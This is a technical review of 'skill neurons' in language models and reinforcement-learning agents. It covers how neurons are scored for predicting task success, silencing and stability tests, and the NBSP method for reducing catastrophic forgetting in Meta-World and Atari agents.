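| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Accuracy | Odds | Probability of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.95 | 19 | 0.33 |
| on | off | 0.95 | 19 | 0.33 |
| off | on | 0.95 | 19 | 0.33 |
| off | off | 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 |

Silencing either unit alone has no effect, so testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters. But among the masks with unit 2 off, unit 1 is on with probability 19/20, or 0.95. The network needs at least one of the two units, which only the joint distribution shows.

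Nam and colleagues define a unit's importance as $1 - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of its on-or-off state in bits. Importance is therefore 0 when both states are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. Across ten separately trained networks, a unit's importance had a correlation of 0.661 with its activation, but many highly active units had little importance.

To measure how much the units depend on each other, researchers compared the entropy of whole masks with the sum of the units' separate entropies. The entropy of whole masks is 9.4 per cent lower than that sum in the two-unit example, and was 4.62 per cent lower on average in their networks. Most of those units seem to contribute more or less independently, so testing them one at a time would have missed little. That may not be true of larger networks. A layer of 24 units has 16.8 million possible masks, and in a network with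 thousands of neurons researchers could test only a tiny sample of them.

### The silencing test for agents

In their main experiments on RL skill neurons, Lan and colleagues protected the neurons during further training rather than silencing them. Protecting these neurons worked better than protecting random ones, but this is only indirect evidence that they produce success, because the result depends on how the whole network changes during that training. A silencing test would leave the weights unchanged and measure whether the finished agent needs the neurons.

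Researchers have carried out interventions of this kind in other robot policies. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of $\pi_{0.5}$ during one task, then inserted them while it was doing another task in a different scene. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. On a real robot arm, the insertion made the robot do the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 out of 26 trials with one arrangement and 18 out of 26 with another. The robot never did so without the insertion, or when they inserted a random direction instead.

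Grant and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which fixing the activations of feed-forward neurons changed a robot's speed and how high it lifted things. Such experiments show that activations inside a policy can control movements, but not that the neurons with the highest predictivity scores are the ones that do so.

Their work also shows that an intervention that looks small can have a large effect. They replaced activations in $\pi_{0.5}$ with reconstructions that had lost the differences between individual movements in a sequence. The error was at most 5 per cent by the usual measure, yet the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Small errors in movement can add up, so it is essential to measure an agent's success over whole episodes.

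For a direct test, a researcher could rank the neurons in the drawer agent's actor by balanced accuracy on one set of episodes, using only steps before the drawer opens, and confirm the scores on another set. The neurons must come from the actor because the critics in Lan and colleagues' agents don't choose actions. Silencing a critic's neuron could change the success rate only if done during training, however well that neuron predicts success.

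The researcher would then replace the activations of the top 10, 50, 200 and 460 neurons with their means and let the agent try again from the same starting positions. The main control would be to do the same to an equal number of neurons that predict success poorly but come from the same layers and have similar outgoing weights and variation in activation. Replacing a third group, chosen by a gradient estimate of each neuron's effect, would show how much performance falls when neurons are selected for their influence. If replacing the predictive neurons harmed performance no more than replacing the control group, the predictive neurons would reflect success without contributing to it.

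With 200 episodes per group, a fall in the success rate from 90 to 80 per cent would be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, and using the same starting positions for each group should make the comparison more precise. Testing three groups at each of four sizes would take 2,400 episodes, or 1.2 million steps if each episode lasts 500. This is a small fraction of what testing every neuron separately would take, so the researcher could repeat the experiment with several independently trained agents.

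A lower success rate could still mean that the intervention had damaged the agent's movements in general. The researcher could check whether the hand still reaches the handle, and whether an agent that has learned several tasks can still do the others. If silencing the grip neuron stops the agent from pulling the drawer open but the hand still reaches the handle, the neuron probably contributes to the pulling step. If the hand no longer reaches the drawer, the neuron may be necessary for any movement.

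The researcher could also try the opposite intervention. They could take pairs of attempts that start from the same saved state, one successful and one failed, and repeat the failed attempt with the predictive neurons' activations copied from the successful one. If the agent then opened the drawer more often than when the researcher copied control neurons' activations instead, the predictive neurons' activations would be helping to produce success. The researcher would have to stop copying before the point where the drawer opened in the successful attempt, because later activations might signal to the agent that the drawer was already open, and it might stop pulling.

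## Whether skill neurons are specific to a task and stable

A neuron that helps a network succeed at a task may do so only with the examples, prompts and trained network used to find it. If a reworded prompt gave a very different list of neurons, the list would depend more on the prompt than on the task, and engineers who relied on it might protect the wrong neurons. A neuron might also rank highly for almost every task because it does something general, such as recognising nouns.

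### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Wang and colleagues ranked RoBERTa's neurons by predictivity for each of their seven tasks and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons and $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s ranks for two tasks. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

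The correlations, averaged over RoBERTa's 12 layers, were clearly higher between tasks of the same type, such as two sentiment tasks, than between tasks of different types. The rankings also became more task-specific from the lowest layer to the highest. This agrees with earlier research suggesting that language models learn general skills in their lower layers and more specific ones in their upper layers. Ackermann and Ohmer found the same difference between similar and dissimilar tasks in RoBERTa and T5. Their pairs of similar tasks included two kinds of paraphrase detection, one using questions from Quora and the other sentences from news articles, so the similarity isn't limited to texts on the same subject.

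However, a rank correlation covers all neurons, while skill neurons are only those ranked highest. Suppose a layer has 3,000 neurons, and the rankings for two tasks differ only in that the top 60 trade places with the next 60. The top 2 per cent for each task then have no neurons in common, but the correlation is still above 0.999. Measuring the overlap between the top-ranked neurons would be more informative.

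The noise tests avoid this problem because they disturb the top neurons first. Accuracy on tweets fell much faster when Wang and colleagues chose neurons by their scores on film reviews than by their scores on a different type of task. Tweets and film reviews differ in length, vocabulary and subject, so this is fairly good evidence that some of the same neurons matter for judging sentiment in both.

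### Words in the text and words in the answer

A neuron could predict sentiment just by responding to words such as "wonderful". To check for this, Wang and colleagues took the top neuron for each task and listed the words whose input vectors were most and least similar to its weights, and the words on which it was most and least active on average. They conclude that the words have little to do with the task. For example, the lists for the task of telling companies from athletes include "pepper" and "Disney".

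The lists for the film reviews in SST-2 are less convincing. The ten words least similar to the top neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which a critic might use about a bad film. The words on which the neuron was least active include "repression", "illegal" and "abusers". So the neuron may respond partly to negative words, though that can't explain all of its accuracy. A stronger test would remove such words from the reviews and measure the neuron's accuracy again.

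A neuron might instead help the model produce the answer word, such as "Positive", and have little to do with judging the review. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the answer words with random ones from RoBERTa's vocabulary. Across five random choices, the neuron rankings had an average correlation of 0.87. Most of the ranking therefore doesn't depend on which words stand for the labels, although the correlation doesn't measure how much the top of the list changed.

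### Whether the neurons come from pre-training

Wang and colleagues argue that skill neurons most likely arise in pre-training, when the model learns to fill in missing words, and that prompt tuning only makes them easier to observe. To test this, they searched for skill neurons using random vectors or a human-written instruction instead of a trained prompt. They also tried random vectors with an untrained model. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the top neuron or, for tasks with three labels, of the top neurons combined.

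| Data set | Guessing | Untrained model, random prompt | RoBERTa, random prompt | RoBERTa, written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 |
| Tweets | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 |

For most tasks, pre-training makes a large difference. On SST-2, the top neuron reaches 78.1 per cent with a random prompt, compared with 52.8 per cent in the untrained model. Prompt tuning never changes a neuron's weights, so those weights must come from pre-training. The experiment also shows that some neurons already distinguish sentiment or topic before anyone has trained a prompt to bring this out.

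Some of the results are weaker. In the untrained model, a neuron separates business news from sports news with 62.7 per cent accuracy, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is probably because the two kinds of article use different words, and even random weights preserve some of that difference.

The tweet results don't support the argument, because the untrained model did as well as RoBERTa. The untrained model's accuracy was also the same in all five trials, to within rounding, which would happen if the classifier gave every tweet the most common label. If so, RoBERTa's neurons did hardly better than always guessing that label, with either kind of untrained prompt.

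On MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the top neurons reach only 39.8 per cent accuracy with a random prompt but 74.7 per cent with a trained one. Pre-training may have produced neurons that can help with this task, but they distinguish the labels well only when the prompt supplies the right input. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the same neurons rank highest with both prompts.

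The noise tests with BitFit and small added layers are stronger evidence, because those models had never used the soft prompts that identified the neurons. Even in those models, the neurons mattered most for tasks of the same type. But neither method changes the neurons' weights, so the skill neurons could still change if a developer retrained the whole model.

### Sentences altered to mislead the model

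A neuron that tracks sentiment should keep doing so when someone adds a typo to a review. Ackermann and Ohmer tested whether the same neurons stay predictive on adversarial examples from the AdversarialGLUE benchmark. They compared the neuron rankings on the original and altered versions of each of three data sets, SST-2, QNLI and QQP (question pairs that may be paraphrases).

The correlations between neurons' rankings on ordinary sentences and on altered ones were 0.57 to 0.84 in T5 but −0.01 to 0.07 in RoBERTa, so in RoBERTa one ranking barely predicted the other.

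Some of the correlation in T5 may come from inactive neurons rather than from skills. Many of T5's neurons are inactive most of the time, and any that are always inactive rank low on every data set, which makes all the rankings more alike. Ackermann and Ohmer tried to correct for T5's generally higher correlations and still found that the rankings matched much more closely in T5 than in RoBERTa.

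On both QQP and QNLI, silencing the neurons found on ordinary data also reduced T5's accuracy on the altered questions more than silencing random neurons did. The same was true of neurons found on altered data when T5 was tested on ordinary data. In RoBERTa, silencing neurons found on one version of the data reduced accuracy on the other no more than silencing random neurons did. But RoBERTa's accuracy on the altered data was below 50 per cent before any neurons were silenced, so it had little ability to lose.

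Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons on misleading data, but their evidence that T5 is robust is thin. T5 scored 59.2 per cent on the altered question pairs, but about 59 per cent of those pairs have the same label, so always giving that label would score about as well. On the altered film reviews, T5 scored 45.4 per cent, almost the same as RoBERTa's 45.3, even though T5's neuron rankings stayed similar. Its only clear advantage was on QNLI, at 60.1 per cent against 45.1. Attackers also designed the altered sentences to mislead BERT and RoBERTa, which gives T5 an advantage unrelated to skill neurons.

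### How many neurons and examples a skill needs

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, looked for skill neurons by their effect on the answer. (This is not the Zhao group that replaced labels with other metrics.) They changed single activations in seven language models and measured the probability of the correct answer. In six of the models, small changes raised or lowered this probability almost linearly for over 90 per cent of the sampled neurons. They call the slope of this relationship the neuron empirical gradient. Measuring it directly takes 100 runs per neuron and prompt, so they estimate it by backpropagation.

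One method finds the neurons for a task by comparing each neuron's gradients for the possible answers to a question. A neuron ranks highly if its gradient for the correct answer is consistently the highest or consistently the lowest. The top neurons then vote on new questions. The researchers choose how many neurons vote, from 1 to 8,192, by testing what works best on separate questions.

One experiment used 22 multiple-choice tasks and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 352,256 feed-forward neurons. Most tasks reached their best accuracy with 256 or fewer neurons, but some that require factual knowledge or common sense needed more. Accuracy kept rising with more training examples, though the gains slowed after 128.

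The number of neurons is less meaningful than it seems. The table shows the best number for several tasks, with the accuracy of the vote in brackets. The prompts had either no solved examples or a few.

| Task | No solved examples | A few solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 2 (69.0%) | 512 (68.9%) |
| Common-sense questions | 16 (53.8%) | 8,192 (63.4%) |
| Facts (MyriadLAMA) | 4 (57.6%) | 4,096 (75.3%) |
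| Grammatical errors | 1,024 (80.5%) | 64 (83.3%) |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1,024 (96.5%) | 64 (96.9%) |

For news topics, the best number of neurons rose from 2 to 512 while accuracy stayed almost the same. The skill probably didn't become 256 times larger. When accuracy hardly depends on the number of neurons used, small differences on the test questions can decide which number comes out best. A small number also doesn't mean that the neurons capture the skill well. For questions about when something was true, four neurons worked best, but their accuracy was only 41.1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

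Zhao and colleagues also divided Llama 2's ranked neurons into groups of 64 and used each group's votes alone to predict the answer. Accuracy fell only gradually from the top groups to the bottom ones, and even the lowest-ranked neurons did better than guessing. Because many different groups can predict the correct answer, a list that changes from one search to the next is harder to interpret. If hundreds of neurons carry nearly the same signal, small differences in the data can reorder them even though the model does the task the same way.

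A better test of stability is therefore whether neurons found in one setting still work in another. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, using 12 prompts with different instructions, solved examples and answer formats. They selected 32 neurons with prompt $X$, tested them with prompt $Y$, and compared them with neurons selected for $Y$:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\max(\mathrm{Acc}_{X \to Y} - \alpha,\ 0)}{\max(\mathrm{Acc}_{Y \to Y} - \alpha,\ 0)}$$

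Here $\alpha$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.5 for PAWS. If neurons selected with $X$ reach 0.78 on $Y$ and neurons selected with $Y$ reach 0.82, the robustness is 0.28/0.32, or about 0.88.

Robustness was close to 1 when only the instruction or the solved examples changed, but it dropped sharply when the answers changed, such as from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across random answer words, but their method measures something different. A neuron empirical gradient is the effect of a neuron's activation on the probability of a particular word, so a neuron that raises the probability of "yes" may not necessarily raise that of "b". Wang and colleagues compared activations with the correct label, and they could train a new soft prompt for each choice of words. The neurons that track whether two sentences mean the same may therefore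 stay the same while the neurons that turn this into an answer change. Testing this would require applying both methods to the same model, on more tasks than PAWS.

### When a subject has neurons of its own

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that related tasks share neurons, but don't explain why some kinds of text would have their own neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, propose that this depends on how different the texts looked in training. They studied three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each and 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. They made one comparison across four school subjects, including biomedicine and the humanities, and another across English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

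For each neuron $n$, they calculated the share of its activity that belongs to each domain $d$:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

where $M_{d,n}$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on texts from that domain. With four domains, a neuron without any preference has a share of 0.25 for each. A neuron with averages of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a share of 0.6 for the domain with the highest average.

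No neuron in any of the models had a share above 0.6 for a school subject, whereas 0.65 to 1.14 per cent of neurons did for languages and code. Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons most characteristic of each domain and compared the damage with that from zeroing random neurons. For languages and code, the damage was almost entirely limited to the domain whose neurons were zeroed. In the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than zeroing random ones, making a typical token about 5,300 times less probable. The loss on English rose by only 0.013.

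Zeroing a school subject's own neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 3 to 8 points on other subjects. The paper describes the damage as flat across subjects, which is somewhat overstated. The difference is much smaller than for languages, but some neurons do seem to matter more to one subject than to the others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Chinese and English texts consist of mostly different tokens, so training on one changes parameters that the other hardly uses. Questions about biology and physics share most of their words, so training on them changes the same parameters. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from models that were already trained. To test it directly, researchers could train several models on data that differ only in how much vocabulary the domains share.

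Neurons characteristic of one domain can also affect performance in another. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons, although the problems are written in English. In the Llama model, zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points. Each figure comes from only 150 problems and one random group of neurons, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

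The large effects for languages also contrast with Le and Li's finding that neurons selected by activation hardly mattered. The studies used different models, selection rules and numbers of neurons. Le and Li also measured question answering, while Armstrong and colleagues measured prediction of running text. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences explains the contrasting results.

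A subject can have skill neurons even if no neurons are devoted to it. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 1.2 on biomedical questions and always 1.0 on questions from the other three subjects. Its share for biomedicine is 1.2/4.2, or about 0.29, so Armstrong and colleagues would find no strong preference. But a threshold of 1.1 separates biomedical questions from the others perfectly. A neuron can therefore be an excellent predictor for one task and still be active, and perhaps necessary, in many others.

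### Agents

There seems to be no published test of whether RL skill neurons recur when an agent is retrained from a different random seed, or whether related tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer, share them. Lan and colleagues identified skill neurons separately for each task. Similar results across their three seeds would show that the method works reliably, but the neurons it selects could still do different things in each agent.

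To compare seeds, a researcher must first match the neurons of different networks. One way is to run both networks on the same recorded states and pair each neuron in one with the neuron in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. If skill neurons recur across seeds, the partners of high-scoring neurons should score higher than the partners of random ones. Two untrained networks, matched the same way, would serve as a control, since neurons in any two networks may correlate with the position of the drawer handle just because it is an input.

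Comparing related tasks is simpler because one agent can learn both, so both rankings cover the same neurons. The researcher should score the final network on both tasks, since learning the second task may have changed what a neuron does. With 460 skill neurons per task, two unrelated rankings would share about 92 neurons by chance. The researcher should use balanced accuracy here too, because neurons with skewed activations could otherwise rank highly for both tasks.

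A large overlap between the neurons for opening and closing a drawer would still need interpretation. A neuron that becomes more active as the drawer opens would have high activation when opening succeeds and low activation when closing succeeds. The score counts both patterns equally, so the neuron could rank near the top for both tasks. The researcher would have to record whether high activation goes with success or failure in each task. If this reverses between the tasks, the neuron probably tracks the drawer's position rather than a movement they share.

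## Using skill neurons: learning without forgetting, pruning and transfer

An agent that can open a drawer usually loses this ability if it then trains only on closing one. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because training adjusts every weight to improve performance on the current task, including the weights that the old task depended on.

Agents can also gradually lose the ability to learn. A ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is negative for every input always outputs 0. Its gradient is also 0, so training no longer changes its incoming weights. If many neurons end up in this state, the agent has fewer left for learning the next task.

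Freezing the whole network would prevent forgetting, but the agent could not learn anything new. Resetting neurons makes room for new skills but may erase old ones. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* starts with a small network, adds neurons and removes dormant ones during training, and has the agent review old experience to limit forgetting. Lan and colleagues keep the network the same size and protect only its skill neurons.

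### How the method protects skill neurons

Lan and colleagues call their method NBSP, for neuron-level balance between stability and plasticity. The agent learns its first task with ordinary soft actor-critic. The method then scores the neurons by how well they predict success, selects the top fifth, and stores 100,000 steps of the agent's experience. While the agent learns the next task, the method multiplies the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights by

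$$\mathrm{mask}(\mathcal{N}) = \begin{cases} 0.2\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Score}(\mathcal{N})\big) & \text{if } \mathcal{N} \text{ is a skill neuron} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a neuron with a score of 0.8, the factor is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Since no score is below 0.5, the factor for a skill neuron never exceeds 0.1. This nearly freezes the neurons, although Lan and colleagues describe it as leaving them room for fine-tuning.

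The other part of the method is experience replay. Every tenth update uses stored experience from earlier tasks instead of experience from the current one, so the agent keeps practising its old skills.

Protecting a neuron's incoming weights doesn't fully protect what the neuron does. The inputs to the first hidden layer are the 39 numbers from the simulator, which keep their meaning, but the inputs to later layers are other neurons, most of which are free to change. A neuron that adds up "the hand is high" and "the fingers are behind the handle" would stop working if training turned one of those inputs into something else. Replay may help, because it penalises changes that spoil the old task.

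*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018) used a similar mask on the units of a network, but learned each unit's importance during training instead of calculating it from a score. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the importance, between 0 and 1, of the two units that a weight connects, the method multiplies the weight's gradient by

$$1 - \min(a_i, a_j)$$

A weight between two units that each have an importance of 0.9 gets a factor of 0.1. If one of the units has an importance of only 0.2, the factor is 0.8. This protects connections between important units, whereas NBSP protects all the incoming weights of a skill neuron, even those from neurons that don't matter for the skill.

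### Whether the mask acts before or after the optimiser

Lan and colleagues trained their agents with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients before it changes the weights. Adam keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of a weight's gradient and another, $\hat{v}$, of its square. It then changes the weight $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, by default $10^{-8}$. Multiplying all of a weight's gradients by 0.04 multiplies both $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ by 0.04, so the factor cancels. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the optimiser, lists this as one of its properties. *Unit Scaling* (2023) points out that the factor can even differ from one weight to the next, provided that it stays constant over time and $\epsilon$ is zero.

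So if the mask acts on the gradient before Adam does, it may hardly protect the neuron. For example, suppose a weight in the actor has a steady gradient of 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.0003. Adam then changes the weight by about 0.0003 per update. A mask of 0.04 reduces the gradient to 0.00004, but the change is still about 0.0003. If the mask acts on Adam's output instead, the change is 0.000012, 25 times smaller.

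There are exceptions. A mask of exactly 0 keeps the gradient at 0, though that requires a perfect score. The factor also has some effect when gradients are about as small as $\epsilon$, and according to *A Deafening Silence* (2026), this slows updates to such weights. When masking starts, $\hat{v}$ takes a while to adjust, so the steps are briefly smaller.

Saha and Roy (2023) ran into this problem in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*. Their method protects directions in the space of a layer's inputs, rather than neurons, by shrinking the part of the gradient that lies along important directions. When they passed the shrunken gradients through Adam, their agent still forgot earlier Atari games, and they solved this by scaling Adam's output instead. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) and *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) also apply their masks to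 the finished update, blocking a weight's update if a gradient estimate indicates that it would increase the loss on what the network has already learned.

Lan and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies the gradient by the mask and subtracts the result from the weights, as in plain gradient descent. But they list Adam in their settings, so it is unclear whether they applied the mask before or after Adam. The name "gradient masking" suggests before, but masking the skill neurons clearly reduced forgetting in the results below, which would be easier to explain if the mask came after. Anyone reusing the method should apply the mask to Adam's output, or at least measure how far the protected weights move.

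### Results on sequences of tasks

In the main experiments, an agent learns two or four Meta-World tasks in turn and then goes through the same tasks again. If $s_{i,j}$ is the success rate on task $j$ after training stage $i$, the average success rate over $k$ stages is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} s_{i,j}$$

At each stage, this averages over the tasks learned so far. The forgetting measure is the average drop from the best earlier success rate on a task:

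$$\mathrm{FM} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=2}^{k}\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j<i}\max_{l<i}\big(s_{l,j} - s_{i,j}\big)$$

For example, an agent learns to open a drawer with a success rate of 1. After it learns to close the drawer, also with a success rate of 1, its success rate at opening the drawer falls to 0.2. Its average success rate is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, and its forgetting is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The average success rate can therefore be fairly high even when an agent forgets a lot. Suppose an agent goes through a two-task cycle twice, always masters the current task and completely forgets the other. Its averages for the four stages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the mean is about 0.63, or 0.67 if a repeated task counts as a separate task. For a four-task cycle, the corresponding means are 0.39 and 0.42.

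The table compares NBSP with whichever of seven other methods had the highest average success rate on each cycle.

| Tasks in the cycle | Success, NBSP | Success, best other method | Forgetting, NBSP | Forgetting, same other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open window, close window | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| open drawer, close drawer | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| press button, open window | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
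| open window, close window, open drawer, close drawer | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| press button, close window, open door, close drawer | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

On the two-task cycles, the other methods did hardly better than an agent that masters each task but completely forgets the other. An agent trained with NBSP kept most of its old skill, and when it returned to a task in the second cycle, it often succeeded before any retraining.

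The four-task results are clearly worse. The agent's success rate on a task fell by an average of 0.48 on one cycle and 0.34 on the other. One possible reason is that protection leaves fewer neurons free to learn with each new task. If a fifth of the neurons were chosen independently for each task and stayed protected, only $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent, would remain free after four tasks.

Other methods beat NBSP on some measures, although Lan and colleagues write that NBSP was better on all of them. CoTASP, which gives each task its own part of the network, had a forgetting measure of 0.01 on the two-task cycles, but only because it had learned almost nothing. Its success rate on a task just after training on it was 0.09 or less. Continual Backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the least-used neurons, learned new tasks better on the longer cycles. Its success rate just after training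 was 0.97 on both of these cycles, compared with 0.89 and 0.95 for NBSP.

CoTASP's results are so poor that they may reflect how well the method suited this set-up more than its merits. The same may be true of Neuron-level Plasticity Control, which also lowers the learning rate of important neurons and is perhaps the method most similar to NBSP. Its success rate on new tasks was between 0.19 and 0.39, so its results are weak evidence about how well it chooses neurons.

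All these figures are averages over three random seeds, with success rates measured over 20 episodes. That is enough data to make a difference between 0.96 and 0.68 convincing, but not a difference of a few points. NBSP's result on the first four-task cycle, for example, varied by ±0.14.

Lan and colleagues rescaled Atari returns so that a random player scores 0 and a human player scores 1. On Pong followed by Bowling, NBSP averaged 0.87, compared with 0.66 for the best other method, and its forgetting measure was only 0.05. On Bank Heist followed by Alien, it averaged 0.57, compared with 0.48 for a method whose result varied by ±0.14. Forgetting was still substantial on this pair, at 0.65, which means that after learning another game the agent's return fell, on average, by about two-thirds of the difference between a random and a human player.

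### Which part of the method makes the difference

NBSP combines masking, replay and a particular choice of neurons. Lan and colleagues tested these separately. The table gives the average success rates on the three two-task cycles.

| Training method | Open and close window | Open and close drawer | Press button, open window |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither masking nor replay | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
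| masking of skill neurons only | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| replay only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| replay and masking of random neurons | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| replay and masking of skill neurons | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Replay alone beats all seven other methods on every cycle in this table. As Lan and colleagues describe them, none of those methods stores experience from earlier tasks. Part of NBSP's lead therefore comes from having old data, and a fairer comparison would give every method the same 100,000 stored steps.

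Masking and replay work much better together than alone. On the button and window tasks, masking raises the success rate by 0.09 and replay by 0.08, but using both raises it by 0.33. A plausible explanation is that masking keeps the skill neurons nearly fixed while replay trains the rest of the network to keep using them. Without replay, the unprotected neurons would drift away from the old task. Replay alone, at one update in ten, may not be enough to keep the skill neurons from changing.

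The fourth row matters most for skill neurons. Adding a random-neuron mask to replay made almost no difference, and may have slightly reduced success on two of the three cycles, while adding a skill-neuron mask raised success by 0.09 to 0.25. So the benefit seems to come from which neurons the method protects, not just from slowing learning in a fifth of the network.

The drawer result is less certain than it looks because random selection varied by ±0.26 across seeds, so some random choices may have worked nearly as well as skill neurons. The button and window tasks give a clearer comparison, with 0.72 ± 0.01 for random neurons and 0.95 ± 0.05 for skill neurons.

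The two groups may also differ in how strongly they are protected. If Lan and colleagues used the same formula for random neurons, one with a score of 0.6 would get a factor of 0.08, while a skill neuron with a score of 0.9 would get 0.02. Giving both groups the same factor would remove this difference. Skill neurons may also be more common in certain layers, so the random neurons should come from the same layers in the same proportions.

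Random selection is also a weak baseline. Lan and colleagues did not test protecting the neurons with the highest activity, the largest weights or the largest gradient estimates of their effect, nor did they test input-based selection. Any of these methods might work as well as the predictivity score.

Another experiment protected neurons only in the actor or only in the critics, with these average success rates:

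| Where the method was applied | Open and close window | Open and close drawer | Press button, open window |
|---|---|---|---|
| actor only | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| critics only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| both | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Protecting the critics helped slightly more than protecting the actor, although the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Lan and colleagues explain that the actor learns from the critics' estimates. If those estimates become inaccurate for a good drawer-opening movement, they gradually push the actor away from it, even if the actor's skill neurons change slowly. Keeping the critics stable therefore also limits the actor's drift.

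The critics don't choose actions, so protecting their neurons helps only by preserving a good training signal for the actor. Much of NBSP's benefit is therefore not evidence that skill neurons produce successful actions. Testing that would require silencing the actor's skill neurons.

If the critics matter so much, another option is to train two of them, one for plasticity and one for stability. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that learn from images in *Resolving the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Reinforcement Learning via Complementary Continual Critics*. They train one critic with Continual Backpropagation to keep it adaptable, and the other with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which slows changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. This method divides the work between whole networks, so it doesn't require identifying which neurons carry a skill.

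On the button and window tasks, success rose with the share of protected neurons up to about a fifth and then declined, so Lan and colleagues chose that share. The 0.95 for the same tasks may therefore slightly overstate how well the method works, but protecting a fifth of the neurons also worked well on the window and drawer cycles, which they had not used to choose the share.

### Neurons that can no longer learn

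Activation may be a poor guide to another property of an agent's neurons, their ability to keep learning. A common measure of whether a neuron is dormant divides its average absolute activation by the average for its layer:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. An existing method, ReDo, resets neurons whose ratio is below a threshold. It gives their incoming weights new random values and sets their outgoing weights to zero.

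In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the activation in this formula with the size of the neuron's gradient. They call this measure GraMa and the corresponding reset method ReGraMa. This is a different Liu group from the one that developed NeuronScope.

Tanh, an activation function that ranges from −1 to 1, illustrates their argument. It is steepest at 0, so a tanh neuron with an activation near 0 can pass on a large gradient and learn quickly. One with an activation near 1 is on the flat part of the curve and may hardly learn at all, yet the activation-based measure would reset the neuron near 0 instead. Liu and colleagues describe two further problems with the measure. Normalisation layers rescale activations, and in networks where several branches merge, the merged activation doesn't show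 what each branch contributed.

In one test, BRO-net, an agent with several branches and normalisation layers, had to make a simulated dog walk. ReDo reset many neurons that still had large gradients and missed many that had small ones. Removing the neurons identified as inactive by the gradient measure also harmed the agent less than removing those identified by the activation measure. On four tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, agents with ReGraMa earned higher returns than agents with ReDo.

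For plain ReLU networks, the two measures largely agree. Liu and colleagues prove that a ReLU neuron that is never active has zero gradient. The converse doesn't always hold, since an active neuron also has zero gradient if, for example, all its outgoing weights are zero. But in an image-classification experiment with a plain ReLU network, resetting neurons chosen by either measure brought similar improvements. The Meta-World agents of Lan and colleagues are simple stacks of fully connected layers, so this challenge would matter more if someone applied their method to more modern designs.

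A small gradient also doesn't always indicate a problem. With Adam, a weight whose gradients are tiny but always have the same sign still changes at nearly the full learning rate. A neuron may also have a small gradient because it already works well, in which case resetting it would delete a skill.

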